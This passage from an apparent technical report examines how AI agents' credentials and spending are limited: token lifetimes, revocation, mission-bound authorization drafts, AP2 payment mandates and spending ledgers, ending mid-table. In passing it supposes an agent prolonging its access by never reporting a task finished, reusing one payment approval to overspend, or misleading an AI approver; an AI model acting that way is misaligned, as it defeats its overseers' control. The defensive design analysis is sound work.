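Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, recounts a similar formula by Michał Piszczek, which replaces *L* with the time from the decision to revoke until the last route is confirmed closed and counts only irreversible harm. In 30 seconds, a person might take two or three meaningful actions, while an agent can make hundreds of calls. At 100 actions per second, an agent could take 90,000 actions before a 15-minute token expires. A short lifetime therefore does little to limit an agent's actions unless something also limits their rate.

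Suppose the accounting server accepts one correction every ten seconds, each of up to $500. The table gives the consequences for an eight-hour job.

| Token lifetime | Tokens needed for the job | Average exposure after revocation | Most corrections after revocation | Their greatest total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 30 seconds | 6 | $3,000 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 2.5 minutes | 30 | $15,000 |
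| 15 minutes | 32 | 7.5 minutes | 90 | $45,000 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 30 minutes | 360 | $180,000 |
| 8 hours | 1 | 4 hours | 2,880 | $1,440,000 |

The company could probably reverse many of these entries, so its actual loss would be smaller.

An eight-hour job uses 96 access tokens if each lasts five minutes. Halving the lifetime halves the exposure but doubles the number of tokens. No manager will approve a new token every five minutes all day, so renewal has to be automatic. The software usually does this with a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that lets it obtain new access tokens without asking the manager again.

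Short lifetimes also bring back some of the dependence on the authorization server that self-contained tokens were meant to avoid. With 300-second tokens, an outage longer than five minutes will stop the agent.

### What revocation cannot undo

The manager may also get a misleading confirmation that a token has been revoked. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies how software asks an authorization server to revoke a token. The server returns the same success code whether it has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid. The standard requires support for revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. AuthHero, an open-source authorization server, returns the success code for a request to revoke an access token but leaves the token valid until it expires. According to its documentation, this is because AuthHero doesn't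 store access tokens, and users should revoke the session or the refresh token instead.

Even an immediate revocation affects only what the agent has yet to do. Zhou and Zhang argue that its effect depends on how far each operation has progressed. Suppose the manager revokes the invoice agent's access at noon:

| Situation at noon | What revocation does | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not yet opened an August invoice | Blocks the read | Nothing |
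| It has saved 200 invoices to its own storage | Nothing | Control what happens to the copies |
| It has submitted a large export that is still running | Nothing | Ask the service to cancel the export |
| It has emailed a price list to a supplier | Nothing | Nobody can recall the information |
| Its order for a $30 document has timed out | Blocks another attempt | Ask the archive whether the first order went through |

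The timed-out order may have gone through, and revoking the agent's access doesn't determine whether it did. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request, the authorization behind it and the fact that its outcome is unknown. Until the archive confirms whether the order went through, the company should treat the $30 as possibly spent.

Queued work is easier to stop if something checks it again before it takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each version of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order enters a queue. Before the order is submitted, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The enforcement point then rejects the order, although its approval was valid when granted.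 Shajari tested stale orders only at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. The method also needs an enforcement point where the action takes effect, which an outside archive may not provide.

An agent may also have created new access while its token was valid. Lane gives examples from Piszczek's essay, such as a new API key, a scheduled export or an extra administrator account. Revoking the original token may leave all of these working, so the company has to decide beforehand what "revoke this agent" includes.

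Piszczek proposes a test of how quickly revocation takes effect. The company issues a credential, uses it through every server and route, revokes it, and keeps sending requests until each route refuses. It then repeats the test with a delayed notification or a server restart. The slowest route matters most, since an attacker needs only one route that still accepts the credential. For privileged changes, Piszczek's sample target is that 99% of revocations take full effect within five seconds.

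### Ending access when the task ends

A credential with a fixed expiry date can give an agent access for longer than it needs. If the credential expires on 31 October but the agent finishes its work on 20 October, it still has access for another 11 days. A company can instead end the credential after an event, such as the end of a session or task, or after a long period without use.

AuthHero's access tokens stop working only when they expire, but TryMellon's can also stop working earlier if someone revokes the session. Introspection then immediately stops approving the token, and services can subscribe to a notification that the session is over. A service that only checks tokens locally and ignores the notification will still accept the token until it expires.

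Tying a credential to a task requires a record of the task. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's draft from July and not an adopted standard, proposes a record called a *mission*. The authorization server stores the task a person approved as a mission and checks that the mission is still active before issuing each token. No token may expire after its mission does. In the draft's example, an agent has access to third-quarter invoices, permission to post ledger entries of up to $500, and a token that lasts 300 seconds. If someone revokes the mission, the current token may still work for up to 300 seconds. The accounting server can prevent this by using introspection, which approves a token only if the mission is also active.

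In the basic version, a mission ends when an authorized party revokes it or its end date passes. McGuinness leaves a "complete" operation to an optional extension. If the agent decides when the task is complete, it can extend its access by never reporting that it has finished. For a task like reconciling third-quarter invoices, it would be better to use the accounting system, which could end the mission once every invoice had a final status. An ongoing task like "keep our invoices reconciled" has no completion point, so only a date or a person can end it.

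An inactivity limit can be set without defining the agent's task. NIST, the US standards institute, requires an inactivity limit for users' login sessions alongside an overall time limit. A similar rule could cancel an agent's credential after three months without use. That would remove abandoned credentials, but a forgotten agent that checks for new invoices every night would keep its access indefinitely.

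A security incident can also trigger revocation. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft from February, proposes a way for a security tool to send an authorization server a command to revoke all of a user's tokens. The invoice agent's token names the manager as the user, so revoking all of her tokens would probably also cut off every other program working on her behalf.

If the message reporting any of these events gets lost, access continues. The essay *The Revocation Horizon* describes a proposed credential, HBHC, that expires when messages from the chain of authority above it stop. A lost message then stops the agent, which is safer for the ledger, though a network fault could interrupt legitimate work. An ordinary end date gives similar protection more slowly, so it makes sense to keep one even when an event is supposed to end the credential first.

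### Recommended lifetimes

Official advice favors short lifetimes but includes little specific to agents. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens to limit the harm from leaks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the same revision explains how software can request refresh tokens, because agents' tasks may run long. South warns that renewing credentials for long tasks must not undermine least privilege, and that the company must be able to revoke an agent's credentials promptly.

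*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, sets a baseline token lifetime. It allows some flexibility where a system has other protections, such as revocation or detection of compromised tokens. The accounting firm KPMG reported in its summary that guidance tailored to AI agents would follow.

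AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* gives figures for research services, not for agents. For tokens that servers can check offline, it recommends a default lifetime of one hour and advises against going below 15 minutes without a specific reason. It bases the default on an hour typically being long enough to reach a service and interact with it, for example by logging in. That reasoning suits a person at a keyboard, but with a one-hour token, the invoice agent could make up to 360 corrections after revocation.

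The company could instead start from the loss it is willing to accept and solve the damage formula for the lifetime:

*L* = *D* / (*r* × *d*)

If the company can tolerate $5,000 of bad corrections after revocation, and the server accepts one $500 correction every ten seconds, the token should last no more than 5,000 / (0.1 × 500) = 100 seconds. The eight-hour job would then need 288 tokens. If that is too many, the company can keep the 300-second token and have the accounting server check the token by introspection before each correction.

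## Renewal by default

An agent can keep working for years with access tokens that each last five minutes. Its software trades a refresh token for a new access token shortly before the old one expires, and nobody has to approve the exchange. Suppose the accounts manager authorizes the invoice agent in October and its refresh token has no expiry date. If the agent runs around the clock, it will have used more than 105,000 access tokens by the following October under that one approval.

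This is *renewal by default*, an extension of authority that happens unless someone stops it. The access token's short lifetime limits how long a thief could use it, but not how long the manager's approval lasts.

### Replacing a credential or deciding again

"Renewal" can mean replacing a credential, which gives the agent the same authority under a new token or key. It can also mean that someone who could end the work decides again whether it should continue.

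Companies have good reason to automate the replacement of expiring credentials, which may happen hundreds of times a day and would interrupt wanted work if it failed. But deciding whether to renew a credential is only worthwhile if renewal can be refused, so a program that renews every credential can't make that decision for the manager.

At each refresh, an ordinary authorization server checks that the refresh token is valid and that the right program is presenting it. It doesn't check whether any work remains, so the result is the same with 900 invoices left or none. *Mission-Bound OAuth*, a series of articles, explains that OAuth determines whether a request is permitted now, but not whether the job should still be running. According to *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, OAuth cannot represent the lasting task that the credentials serve. McGuinness points out that a consent record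 doesn't solve this problem, because it proves that someone approved the work but doesn't govern the work afterwards. The credential can therefore remain secure after the work is no longer authorized.

### How authority renews itself

Refresh tokens often have their own lifetime, but it may never end an agent's access. Many authorization servers issue a new refresh token at every use and cancel the old one (*rotation*). Suppose each refresh token lasts 30 days. If every replacement gets a new 30 days, an agent that refreshes every five minutes never reaches the limit, and only an agent that sits idle for 30 days loses access. If replacements instead keep the original end date, access ends 30 days after the approval. A settings page that lists "refresh token lifetime: 30 days" could be describing either policy.

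Some prepaid accounts also renew automatically, reloading from a bank account or credit card when the balance runs low. Suppose the manager puts $200 on the agent's card and sets it to add another $200 whenever the balance drops below $50. If the agent gets stuck and places the same $30 order 100 times, it spends $3,000, and the card reloads 15 times without declining a purchase. The balance now limits only the size of a single purchase, and the limit on total spending is whatever the funding account will cover.

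A cap that resets each month limits the rate of spending, but without an end date it doesn't limit the total. The table shows the most the agent can spend on documents if nobody makes another decision.

| Arrangement | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for the job | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $200 a month for three months | $200 | $600 | $600 |
| $200 a month with no end date | $200 | $2,400 | $4,800 |
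| $200 balance that reloads | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The $2,400 figure assumes that the year begins when the cap resets. If the agent starts on 15 October and the cap resets on the first of each month, the agent can spend $2,600 over the next 12 months, because they include parts of 13 calendar months. It can spend $400 in two days by using one month's allowance on 31 October and the next month's on 1 November.

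The amount at risk depends on how long the arrangement runs between reviews. If *C* is the monthly cap and somebody reviews the job every *m* months, the agent can spend *C* × *m* between reviews. With a cap of $200 a month, a review every six months leaves $1,200 at risk. Switching to a cap of about $46 a week would smooth out the spending but leave the six-month total almost unchanged.

A scheduler can renew an agent's whole mandate at once. Suppose the company starts the invoice agent every night with a new token and a new $40 allowance for model calls. Each run ends on its own and stays within its limits, but 365 runs can cost $14,600. If the last third-quarter invoice is settled on 20 October, the agent still starts on 21 October and may find nothing to do or start rechecking settled invoices. The schedule can also keep running after the manager leaves the company, and her successor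 may not know it exists.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, human intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, the software firm Salesloft's chat tool for company websites, to copy data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated, dated the data thefts to between 8 and 18 August and knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

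Each of these organizations had at some point connected Drift to its Salesforce account. The tokens issued then still worked, so the intruders didn't need a password or a new approval. The thefts through Salesforce ended after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

If these connections had expired unless customers confirmed them each year, the intruders would have found fewer working tokens. But customers who still used Drift would presumably have confirmed, and the intruders could have used those customers' tokens anyway. Requiring renewal removes access that nobody wants any more, but access that people do want needs other protection, such as binding tokens to a key stored where an intruder can't reach it.

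### Tying renewal to an approved task

McGuinness's draft ties each refresh to a mission, the stored record of an approved task. The procedure for the invoice job would be as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The agent's software sends the authorization server a description of the task, with a goal, the servers it needs and an end date. It can also propose a maximum number of token requests.
2. **Translation.** The authorization server turns the description into specific permissions, such as reading invoices issued from July to September and posting entries of up to $500.
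3. **Approval.** The authorization server shows the manager those permissions. Showing her only the goal doesn't satisfy the draft, because "reconcile the invoices" doesn't tell her what the agent will be able to do.
4. **Storage.** If she agrees, the server stores the task and the permissions, along with a digital fingerprint of each that would reveal any later change. Every token carries the fingerprint of the permissions.
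5. **Refresh.** Each time the agent asks for a new token, the server checks that the mission is still active and that the agent has requests left. It makes these checks and issues the token in one indivisible step, so an agent can't slip in a request after the server has recorded a revocation. No token may last beyond the mission's end date.
6. **Widening.** The server refuses any request for a new resource, a new type of action, a looser condition or a longer duration. Any of these needs a new approval.

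Refreshing is still automatic, but it now fails once the approval has ended. At step 5, the server only checks whether the approval is still in effect and doesn't reconsider the task, so the length of the approval determines how long the agent can keep refreshing its credentials.

The draft requires an end date but sets no maximum, so a mission ending in 2036 would comply. The agent's software proposes the date, and the mission record copies it. In McGuinness's example, someone approves a third-quarter reconciliation on 15 October and the mission runs for 77 days, until 31 December. The manager in this report's example wants the work to stop on 31 October, 16 days after that approval, so she would have to notice the date and reject the proposal.

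The maximum number of token requests can end the work sooner. McGuinness calls each request a *derivation* and sets the example's limit at 200. An ordinary refresh counts as one even if it produces both a new access token and a new refresh token, and failed requests don't count. With tokens that last 300 seconds, 200 requests provide at most

200 × 300 seconds = 60,000 seconds, or 16 hours and 40 minutes

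of token time. An agent that uses one token after another for eight hours a day needs 96 a day and will run out 40 minutes into the third day. It then needs a new approval, even though the mission has weeks left to run.

This limits how long the agent can act, but not how much it can do in that time. At one correction every ten seconds, the agent can post 30 corrections with each token, or 6,000 with all 200. If each correction is for $500, the total is $3 million. The limit is also optional, so a company has to make sure its missions include one.

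### Missions in the AAuth protocol

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol for agents instead of an extension to OAuth. A *person server* represents the person or organization the agent works for and handles consent on their behalf. The June version has no refresh tokens. When a token expires, the agent must ask the service it wants to use, such as the accounting server, for a signed statement of the access it is requesting. The agent then takes this statement to the person server to get a new token.

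The accounting server can therefore narrow or refuse access at every renewal, whereas an OAuth refresh token lets the agent renew access through the authorization server alone. But the accounting server applies only its own policy. It can refuse because the company has closed the third-quarter books, but it may have no record that the manager has given the job to someone else.

The person server has better information, but it doesn't have to ask a person each time. Hardt also advises agents to renew tokens before they expire, to avoid interruptions. Removing the refresh token therefore adds another party that can refuse a renewal, but ordinary renewals can still go through without anyone thinking about them.

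AAuth also has optional missions. In *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, McGuinness withdraws his earlier claim that the protocol had no clear place for lasting authority over a task. The two kinds of mission work quite differently.

| | McGuinness, July 2026 | Hardt, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the approved task | A written goal plus structured permissions | A description in plain language, with an optional list of tools |
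| End date | Required | Not among the listed fields |
| Check on new requests | The authorization server compares permissions | The person server considers the description and a log of what the agent has done |
| Usual end | The end date passes or someone revokes the mission | The agent submits a summary and the user accepts it |
| Wider authority | Requires a new approval | Depends on how the decision-maker reads the description |

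Hardt chose plain language because some questions can't be reduced to rules. A server can check whether an agent has permission to book flights, but it can't tell from a list of permissions whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. The person server can put that question to a human or an AI model, along with the mission's description and the agent's reasons.

A mission written in ordinary language is less precise than a fixed limit. One of Hardt's examples is a trip to Japan with a budget of "around $5k". A sensible person would know what that means, but it doesn't give a server an exact amount at which to refuse a payment. An invoice agent with a mission to "keep our records accurate" could argue that almost any renewal fits that mission.

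The June version also relies on the agent to start the usual process for ending a mission. When the agent determines that it has finished, it submits a summary, and the mission ends if the user accepts. If the user asks a follow-up question instead, the mission stays active. An agent that never submits a summary keeps its mission until someone ends it another way. The June version leaves the procedure for revoking missions to a companion document.

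AAuth has no way to pause a mission. Hardt explains that the person server can't contact the agent to tell it to resume, so the agent would have to keep checking whether it could. He prefers to end the mission and create a new one. If the manager wanted to stop the invoice job in November and restart it in January, she would have to approve it again, and could consult the old mission's log.

Both proposals are Internet-Drafts by individuals. These are working documents, not standards, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted neither. McGuinness's draft dates from 6 July and expires on 7 January 2027 unless he submits a new version. Hardt published version 11 on 25 September, and it expires on 29 March 2027. His protocol is changing quickly. In June, an approved description could never change, but the September version has a new section on updating missions. It still has only two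 mission states.

### Objections to mission-bound tokens

McGuinness admits several limits of his design. Revoking a mission normally leaves issued tokens working until they expire. A companion draft also lets another company's authorization server issue tokens for the same mission. The original server can't detect those tokens, so they don't count toward the 200.

The design also doesn't check individual actions. McGuinness considers it enough for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, but says an agent that takes consequential actions on its own needs another system to check each one. The forty $480 corrections requested by a dishonest supplier would all fit within an active mission. The basic draft has no cumulative caps on spending or activity; McGuinness leaves those to an experimental companion document. It also can't express a rule such as "the agent may read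 bank details and may send emails, but may not put bank details in emails".

The stored fingerprints prove what the authorization server recorded, but not that the manager's screen showed it correctly or that she understood it. When the mission ends, the draft requires her to approve any new one, but it has no means of making her reconsider, so she may approve another just like it without reading it.

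A stricter rule on widening missions could encourage an agent's developers to request broad ones at the start, so that the agent doesn't have to stop work and wait for the manager each time it needs another permission. McGuinness recommends a separate, narrow mission for each task, but a company has to be willing to accept the interruptions.

McGuinness's series *Mission-Bound OAuth* ends by questioning whether missions belong in OAuth at all. The authorization server is good at issuing tokens, but the facts that should end the invoice job are elsewhere. The accounting system records which invoices remain, and the manager knows whether the company still needs the work. Someone would have to get this information to the authorization server, which a different department runs.

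OAuth also controls only some of the ways an agent's authority is renewed. If the manager revokes the invoice agent's mission, the agent's next request for a token fails, but the scheduler still starts the agent every night and the prepaid card still reloads. A separate service could keep the mission record, and the authorization server, the scheduler and the card system could all check it before renewing anything. The company could then end the job in one place, although a failure of that service could stop every job.

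### What would make renewal a real decision

An end date changes the default, so the agent's work stops unless someone renews it. The end date alone does not make that person consider whether the work should continue. To encourage this, a company could ask a different person to approve the renewal, require a report on the work, or reduce the allowance each time.

A different approver might help because the manager who started the job wants it finished and may not want to admit it was a bad idea. The finance director has less at stake. McGuinness's draft allows someone other than the user to approve a mission, but it records only one approver. A company that wants both the manager and the director to agree has to collect the second approval outside the protocol.

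The evidence for requiring a second approver is indirect. Saltzer and Schroeder based their argument for requiring two keys on examples, not on measurements of how carefully people renew access. The Progent tests, which assumed an attentive reviewer, support careful review but don't show that a second approver would be more careful than the first. Hardt expects that AI models could take over more of these decisions as they improve. A model wouldn't get bored, but a misleading explanation from the agent might persuade it too.

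A report gives the approver something to decide on, but it matters who writes it. When the person server asks for consent, the September version of AAuth requires it to distinguish the agent's statements from those of the service that holds the data. That version also forbids approval based only on the agent's statements if the service has provided its own account of the same operation. Hardt's reason is that "the agent chooses the words and gains from being believed".

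The same reasoning applies to a request for another month of work. The invoice agent might write that it is "continuing to resolve outstanding discrepancies". Suppose the accounting server's records show that 1,188 of the 1,200 invoices have a final status, and that the agent posted 340 corrections in October and 2 in November. If the card issuer's records show that the agent spent $190 in November, the manager can see that she paid $95 per correction that month. She might still renew, since the last 12 invoices could be large.

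McGuinness's missions can include success criteria, such as "All Q3 invoices reconciled", which the manager sees when she approves the task. The draft forbids the authorization server from using them to control access. A badly worded criterion therefore can't grant or block access, but meeting a criterion also doesn't end the mission. Both authors argue for these rules, but neither has measured whether better reports lead people to refuse more renewals.

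A falling allowance works even if nobody reads anything. Suppose the agent gets $200 in the first month, and each renewal provides a fixed fraction *q* of the previous month's amount. However many times the manager renews, the total stays below

$200 / (1 − *q*)

If an agent's first allowance is $200 and each later one is half the previous one, the agent can never spend more than $400 in total. If each is 80% of the previous one, the limit is $1,000. These limits follow from arithmetic and hold as long as the card issuer enforces the amounts and nobody resets them.

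The value of *q* also determines when someone has to think about the job again. If the agent needs $60 a month, a halving allowance falls short in the third month, when it reaches $50. At 80%, it falls short in the seventh month, at about $52. The manager then has to give a reason for an increase, where before she only had to let things continue.

A shrinking allowance suits a job that should be winding down, such as reconciling a single quarter. An agent that handles new invoices every month never needs less money, so the allowance will regularly interrupt useful work. The manager may then start with $500 instead of $200, which raises the limit on total spending at *q* = 0.8 from $1,000 to $2,500, slightly more than the $2,400 a year that the fixed monthly cap allowed.

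## Limiting what an agent may pay

The invoice agent may spend up to $200 on documents from the outside archive. Suppose each document costs $30 and the agent has already bought five, for $150. It then orders a delivery note that could settle a disputed shipment. This sixth purchase should go through, since it would bring the total to only $180. A seventh order would look just like the previous six, but it should fail because it would bring the total to $210.

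The company could pay the archive with a virtual card, a bank mandate, signed permissions under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or a program on a blockchain. (None of them restrains an agent that has borrowed the manager's own login to the archive, where the company's main card may be on file.)

### A virtual card

A virtual card is a card number that a company can create for one purpose. The manager could give the agent a card that allows up to $30 per payment and $200 in total, works only at information services and expires at the end of October.

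When the agent enters the card number, the archive's bank sends a request through the card network to the *issuer*, the institution that provided the card. The request contains the amount, the merchant's name and a four-digit code for its line of business. The issuer checks these against the card's limits, adds the $30 to its running total and approves the purchase. It declines the seventh purchase because the total would exceed the cap. The manager can raise the cap through the company's account with the issuer.

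The category code describes the merchant, not the item, so an archive that also sells market reports can charge the card for those too. A card expires at the end of a month, which suits a job ending on 31 October. For a job ending on 20 October, the manager would have to cancel the card herself or find an issuer that offers a separate end date.

The final charge can also exceed the amount the issuer approved. Hotels and restaurants may add extras or a tip afterwards, and some merchants can submit a charge without asking for approval first. A card can therefore exceed its cap, though this is unlikely with a fixed-price document.

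### A bank mandate

In the UK, a company can let a payment firm draw money from its bank account through a *variable recurring payment*. A manager agrees on limits with the firm, including a maximum per payment, a maximum per period and an end date, then logs in to the company's bank to confirm them. The firm can then send payments without asking her again, and the bank refuses any that exceed the limits. Her consent can also name the account that receives the money.

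Suppose the manager sets this up on 15 October, with the same figures in pounds: £30 per payment, £200 a month and an end date of 31 October. What the monthly limit allows depends on when the month begins. If it begins with her consent, the first month runs into November, so £200 is the limit for the whole job. If it follows the calendar, the bank scales the first month's limit to the days remaining:

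£200 × 17/31 = £109.68

The agent could then buy three documents, and the bank would refuse the fourth.

The bank checks the limits and tracks how much of them has been used. To raise a limit, the manager has to confirm a new consent with the bank, which neither the agent nor the payment firm can do without her login.

A bank has even less information about the purchase than a card issuer, because a transfer specifies a recipient and an amount but no category. A transfer also lacks the card networks' *chargeback* procedure for recovering money from a merchant. Regulators required the UK's nine largest banks to support these payments for transfers between a customer's own accounts, but their availability for paying a business like the archive depends on commercial agreements.

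### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Card issuers and banks check payments without knowing what the customer wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, adds signed evidence of what the user approved, and the companies involved check each purchase against it. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for login standards, now hosts the work to standardize AP2.

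AP2 calls its signed documents mandates. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* covers what it may pay. Each can be *open*, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or *closed*, meaning that it authorizes one specific purchase. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, buying the delivery note would work as follows:

1. **Approval.** The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. A *trusted surface*, a screen with no language model behind it, shows them to the manager and has them signed if she agrees. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
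2. **Order.** The manager leaves. The agent selects the delivery note, and the archive sends back a signed checkout that lists the item and the price.
3. **The agent's signature.** The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its private key. Both carry a fingerprint of the archive's checkout, so they don't work for any other order.
4. **Payment check.** A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, receives the open and closed payment mandates. It verifies the signatures, compares the payment with the manager's limits and issues a payment token. The card network may check the payment mandates too.
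5. **Order check.** The archive receives the token and the checkout mandates, and compares the order with the manager's limits on what the agent may buy.
6. **Settlement.** The archive's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The archive and the processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary code has to make all these checks, even if a company uses a language model to communicate with the agent. If the manager is present for the purchase, she approves the closed mandates herself and doesn't need open ones.

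The "user's signature" can come from the manager's own device, which signs with a credential that a trusted issuer gave her. It can also come from the company that supplies the agent, which signs for her after she agrees on its screen. The merchant and the credential provider then have to trust that company to keep its signing key away from the agent.

#### What the manager can limit

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limits, which it calls constraints. These are the most relevant ones for the invoice agent:

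| Constraint | What it limits | Setting for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| `payment.amount_range` | Each payment | At most $30 |
| `payment.budget` | The total of all payments | $200 |
| `payment.agent_recurrence` | How often the agent may reuse the payment mandate | Whenever needed, up to six times |
| `payment.allowed_payees` | Who receives the money | The archive |
| `payment.execution_date` | When the payment may take place | No later than 31 October |
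| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | Where the agent may shop | The archive |
| `checkout.line_items` | Which items it may buy | Left out |

Only the last constraint could prevent the agent from buying the wrong document. But it works from a list of item numbers, and on 15 October nobody knows which documents the agent will need. AP2 also doesn't support spreading one list over several orders. The manager would probably leave this constraint out, in which case the archive could check only that it is itself an allowed merchant.

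A company that checks a mandate must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as a failed check, just as RFC 9396 requires authorization servers to refuse fields they don't understand. The company can also return an error that brings the manager back to approve the purchase herself.

The amount range and the budget may use different units. The amount range is in cents, so a $200 maximum is written as 20000. The documentation doesn't specify a unit for the budget, but its example, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. If the agent's software writes a $200 budget as 20000 and the credential provider reads that number as dollars, the cap becomes $20,000. The manager wouldn't notice the error if the trusted surface also treated the number as cents and displayed $200.

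AP2 recommends giving open mandates the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The mandates in its examples last one hour, which is enough to buy a pair of shoes. The invoice agent buys documents over two weeks, so the manager must sign either a mandate that lasts until 31 October or a series of shorter ones. The expiry date is especially important because, under AP2, the agent's own software should let users manage active mandates, and managing them through an outside trusted surface is out of scope.

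#### Who keeps the total

Checking a payment against the budget means adding it to everything the agent has already spent under the same open mandate. AP2 requires this calculation but doesn't specify who keeps the total. The archive can't keep it, because it receives the checkout mandates but not the budget. The credential provider is the obvious choice, since it checks every payment before issuing a token and receives a receipt afterwards.

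Even a careful credential provider can count only the payments it sees, so a payment mandate that allowed cards from two providers would have the same weakness as two archives with separate counts. The manager could prevent this by allowing only one card. If both cards were on the same card network, the network could keep the total instead.

It isn't clear that any verifier does this yet. In August 2026, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, and Google's own public code covers only part of the protocol. Farigate sells a gate that verifies agents' actions. According to its documentation, the gate records AP2's budget and recurrence constraints but doesn't yet enforce them across payments, though Farigate plans to add this. If a company relied on that gate alone, the seventh purchase would go through.

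*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, lets a token carry a budget, such as 50 cents. The budget is a ceiling for that token. The verifier doesn't track what the agent has spent in total, and the protocol leaves that to whatever system runs the agent.

#### A rule the agent is supposed to follow

AP2 has a separate rule against using one approval for several purchases. Once an agent has presented an open mandate, it must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Without this rule, an agent with permission to buy one $30 document could present the same open mandate with ten different orders and spend $300. Each of the ten closed mandates would have valid signatures and stay within the $30 limit.

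The rule applies to the agent, but AP2 also states that all language models and agents "MUST be considered potential attackers", and a misled or malicious agent is the kind that would break the rule. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, which in technical standards means that they are not required to.

AP2 suggests a partial solution in which ordinary code holds the agent's private key and inspects every closed mandate before signing it. The language model must not be able to tamper with the receipts. If the developers build the agent this way, the rule becomes an enforced limit, because the model can't produce a second signature. But the archive and the credential provider can't tell from a signature whether such code exists. They have to trust the agent's developers, or keep their own record of which open mandates the agent has used.

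The rule, read literally, also conflicts with the recurrence constraint, which is meant to let an agent reuse a mandate after a *successful* purchase. Aviv and colleagues interpret AP2 as allowing reuse only when the recurrence and budget constraints permit it and the purchases stay within every cumulative limit. This interpretation is sensible, but it again requires someone to keep a running total.

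*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), written before version 0.2, proposes that verifiers themselves accept each mandate only once. This takes little memory, because the amount needed depends on how many transactions are in progress at once, not on how many there have been. But it doesn't limit the agent's total spending. A verifier that stops the agent from using one closed mandate twice will still accept seven different ones for $30 each.

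### Keeping a ledger in front of the payment provider

A company can put its own ledger between an agent and its payment method instead of waiting for AP2's verifiers to track spending. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment system that calculates an agent's daily spending from completed payments and blocks requests that would exceed the budget. In its experiments, this reduced total spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with paying for every request. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the system blocked those that were over budget. The cap worked, but these figures depend on how low the experimenters set it.

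An agent can exceed its spending cap if the system counts only completed payments. Suppose an agent with a $200 cap has spent $180 and places two $15 orders at once. If the system checks both orders before either payment is complete, it calculates a total of $195 for each and approves both, so the agent ends up spending $210.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that limits each payment before the agent can make it. The system first records the merchant and a maximum amount in a ledger outside the agent's control. It then requests a payment credential from the provider that can be charged up to that amount, such as a single-use virtual card. If the request times out, the system repeats it with the same identifier so that the provider doesn't issue a second one.

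The proof that this respects the budget is short. Let *qᵢ* be the limit on card *i*, *cᵢ* the amount merchants charge to it, and *B* the budget, including any fees. The provider makes sure that *cᵢ* ≤ *qᵢ* for every card, and the ledger makes sure that the limits add up to no more than *B*. Therefore

Σ*cᵢ* ≤ Σ*qᵢ* ≤ *B*

For the invoice agent, six $30 cards total $180. A seventh entry would bring the ledger to $210, so the system doesn't request that card. If the system crashes after writing an entry, the ledger overstates spending, which might block a legitimate purchase but can't cause an overspend. This protection still depends on the provider enforcing each card's limit and on the agent having no other way to pay.

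### Spending permissions on a blockchain

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. If the company holds digital dollars there, it can use a contract to limit what the agent withdraws. One example is Spend Permissions, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The manager signs a permission that lists the company's account, the agent's account, the currency, the allowance per period, the length of each period, and the permission's start and end.

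To buy the delivery note, the agent asks the contract for $30. The contract checks that the request comes from the agent's account, that the date is between the start and the end, and that the withdrawal fits within what remains of the allowance. If any check fails, no money moves. The contract also keeps the count. At time *t*, the number of complete periods since the start is

*n* = ⌊(*t* − start) / period⌋

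where the brackets mean rounding down. Whenever *n* goes up, the agent gets a new allowance. Rounding up instead gives the most it can withdraw over the life of the permission:

allowance × ⌈(end − start) / period⌉

An agent with an allowance of $200 per period, valid for the 17 days from 15 October to the end of 31 October, can withdraw $200 in total if the period is 30 days. If the period is 7 days, it can withdraw $600, because the 17 days include parts of three periods. A manager who wants to cap the total should choose a period at least as long as the job.

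Nobody, including Coinbase, can edit a signed permission. To raise the cap, whoever holds the key to the company's account signs a new permission. The old one remains valid unless someone revokes it, and the contract counts the two separately. If the manager adds a $300 permission and forgets to revoke the $200 one, the agent can withdraw $500.

The contract strictly enforces its total but doesn't control the purchase, because it sends the money to the agent's own account, and from there the agent can pay anyone. Blockchain payments are normally final, so if the agent pays the wrong company, the manager has to ask that company for the money back.

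| System | Who checks the cap | Who keeps the count | Who can raise the cap | What the checker learns about the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
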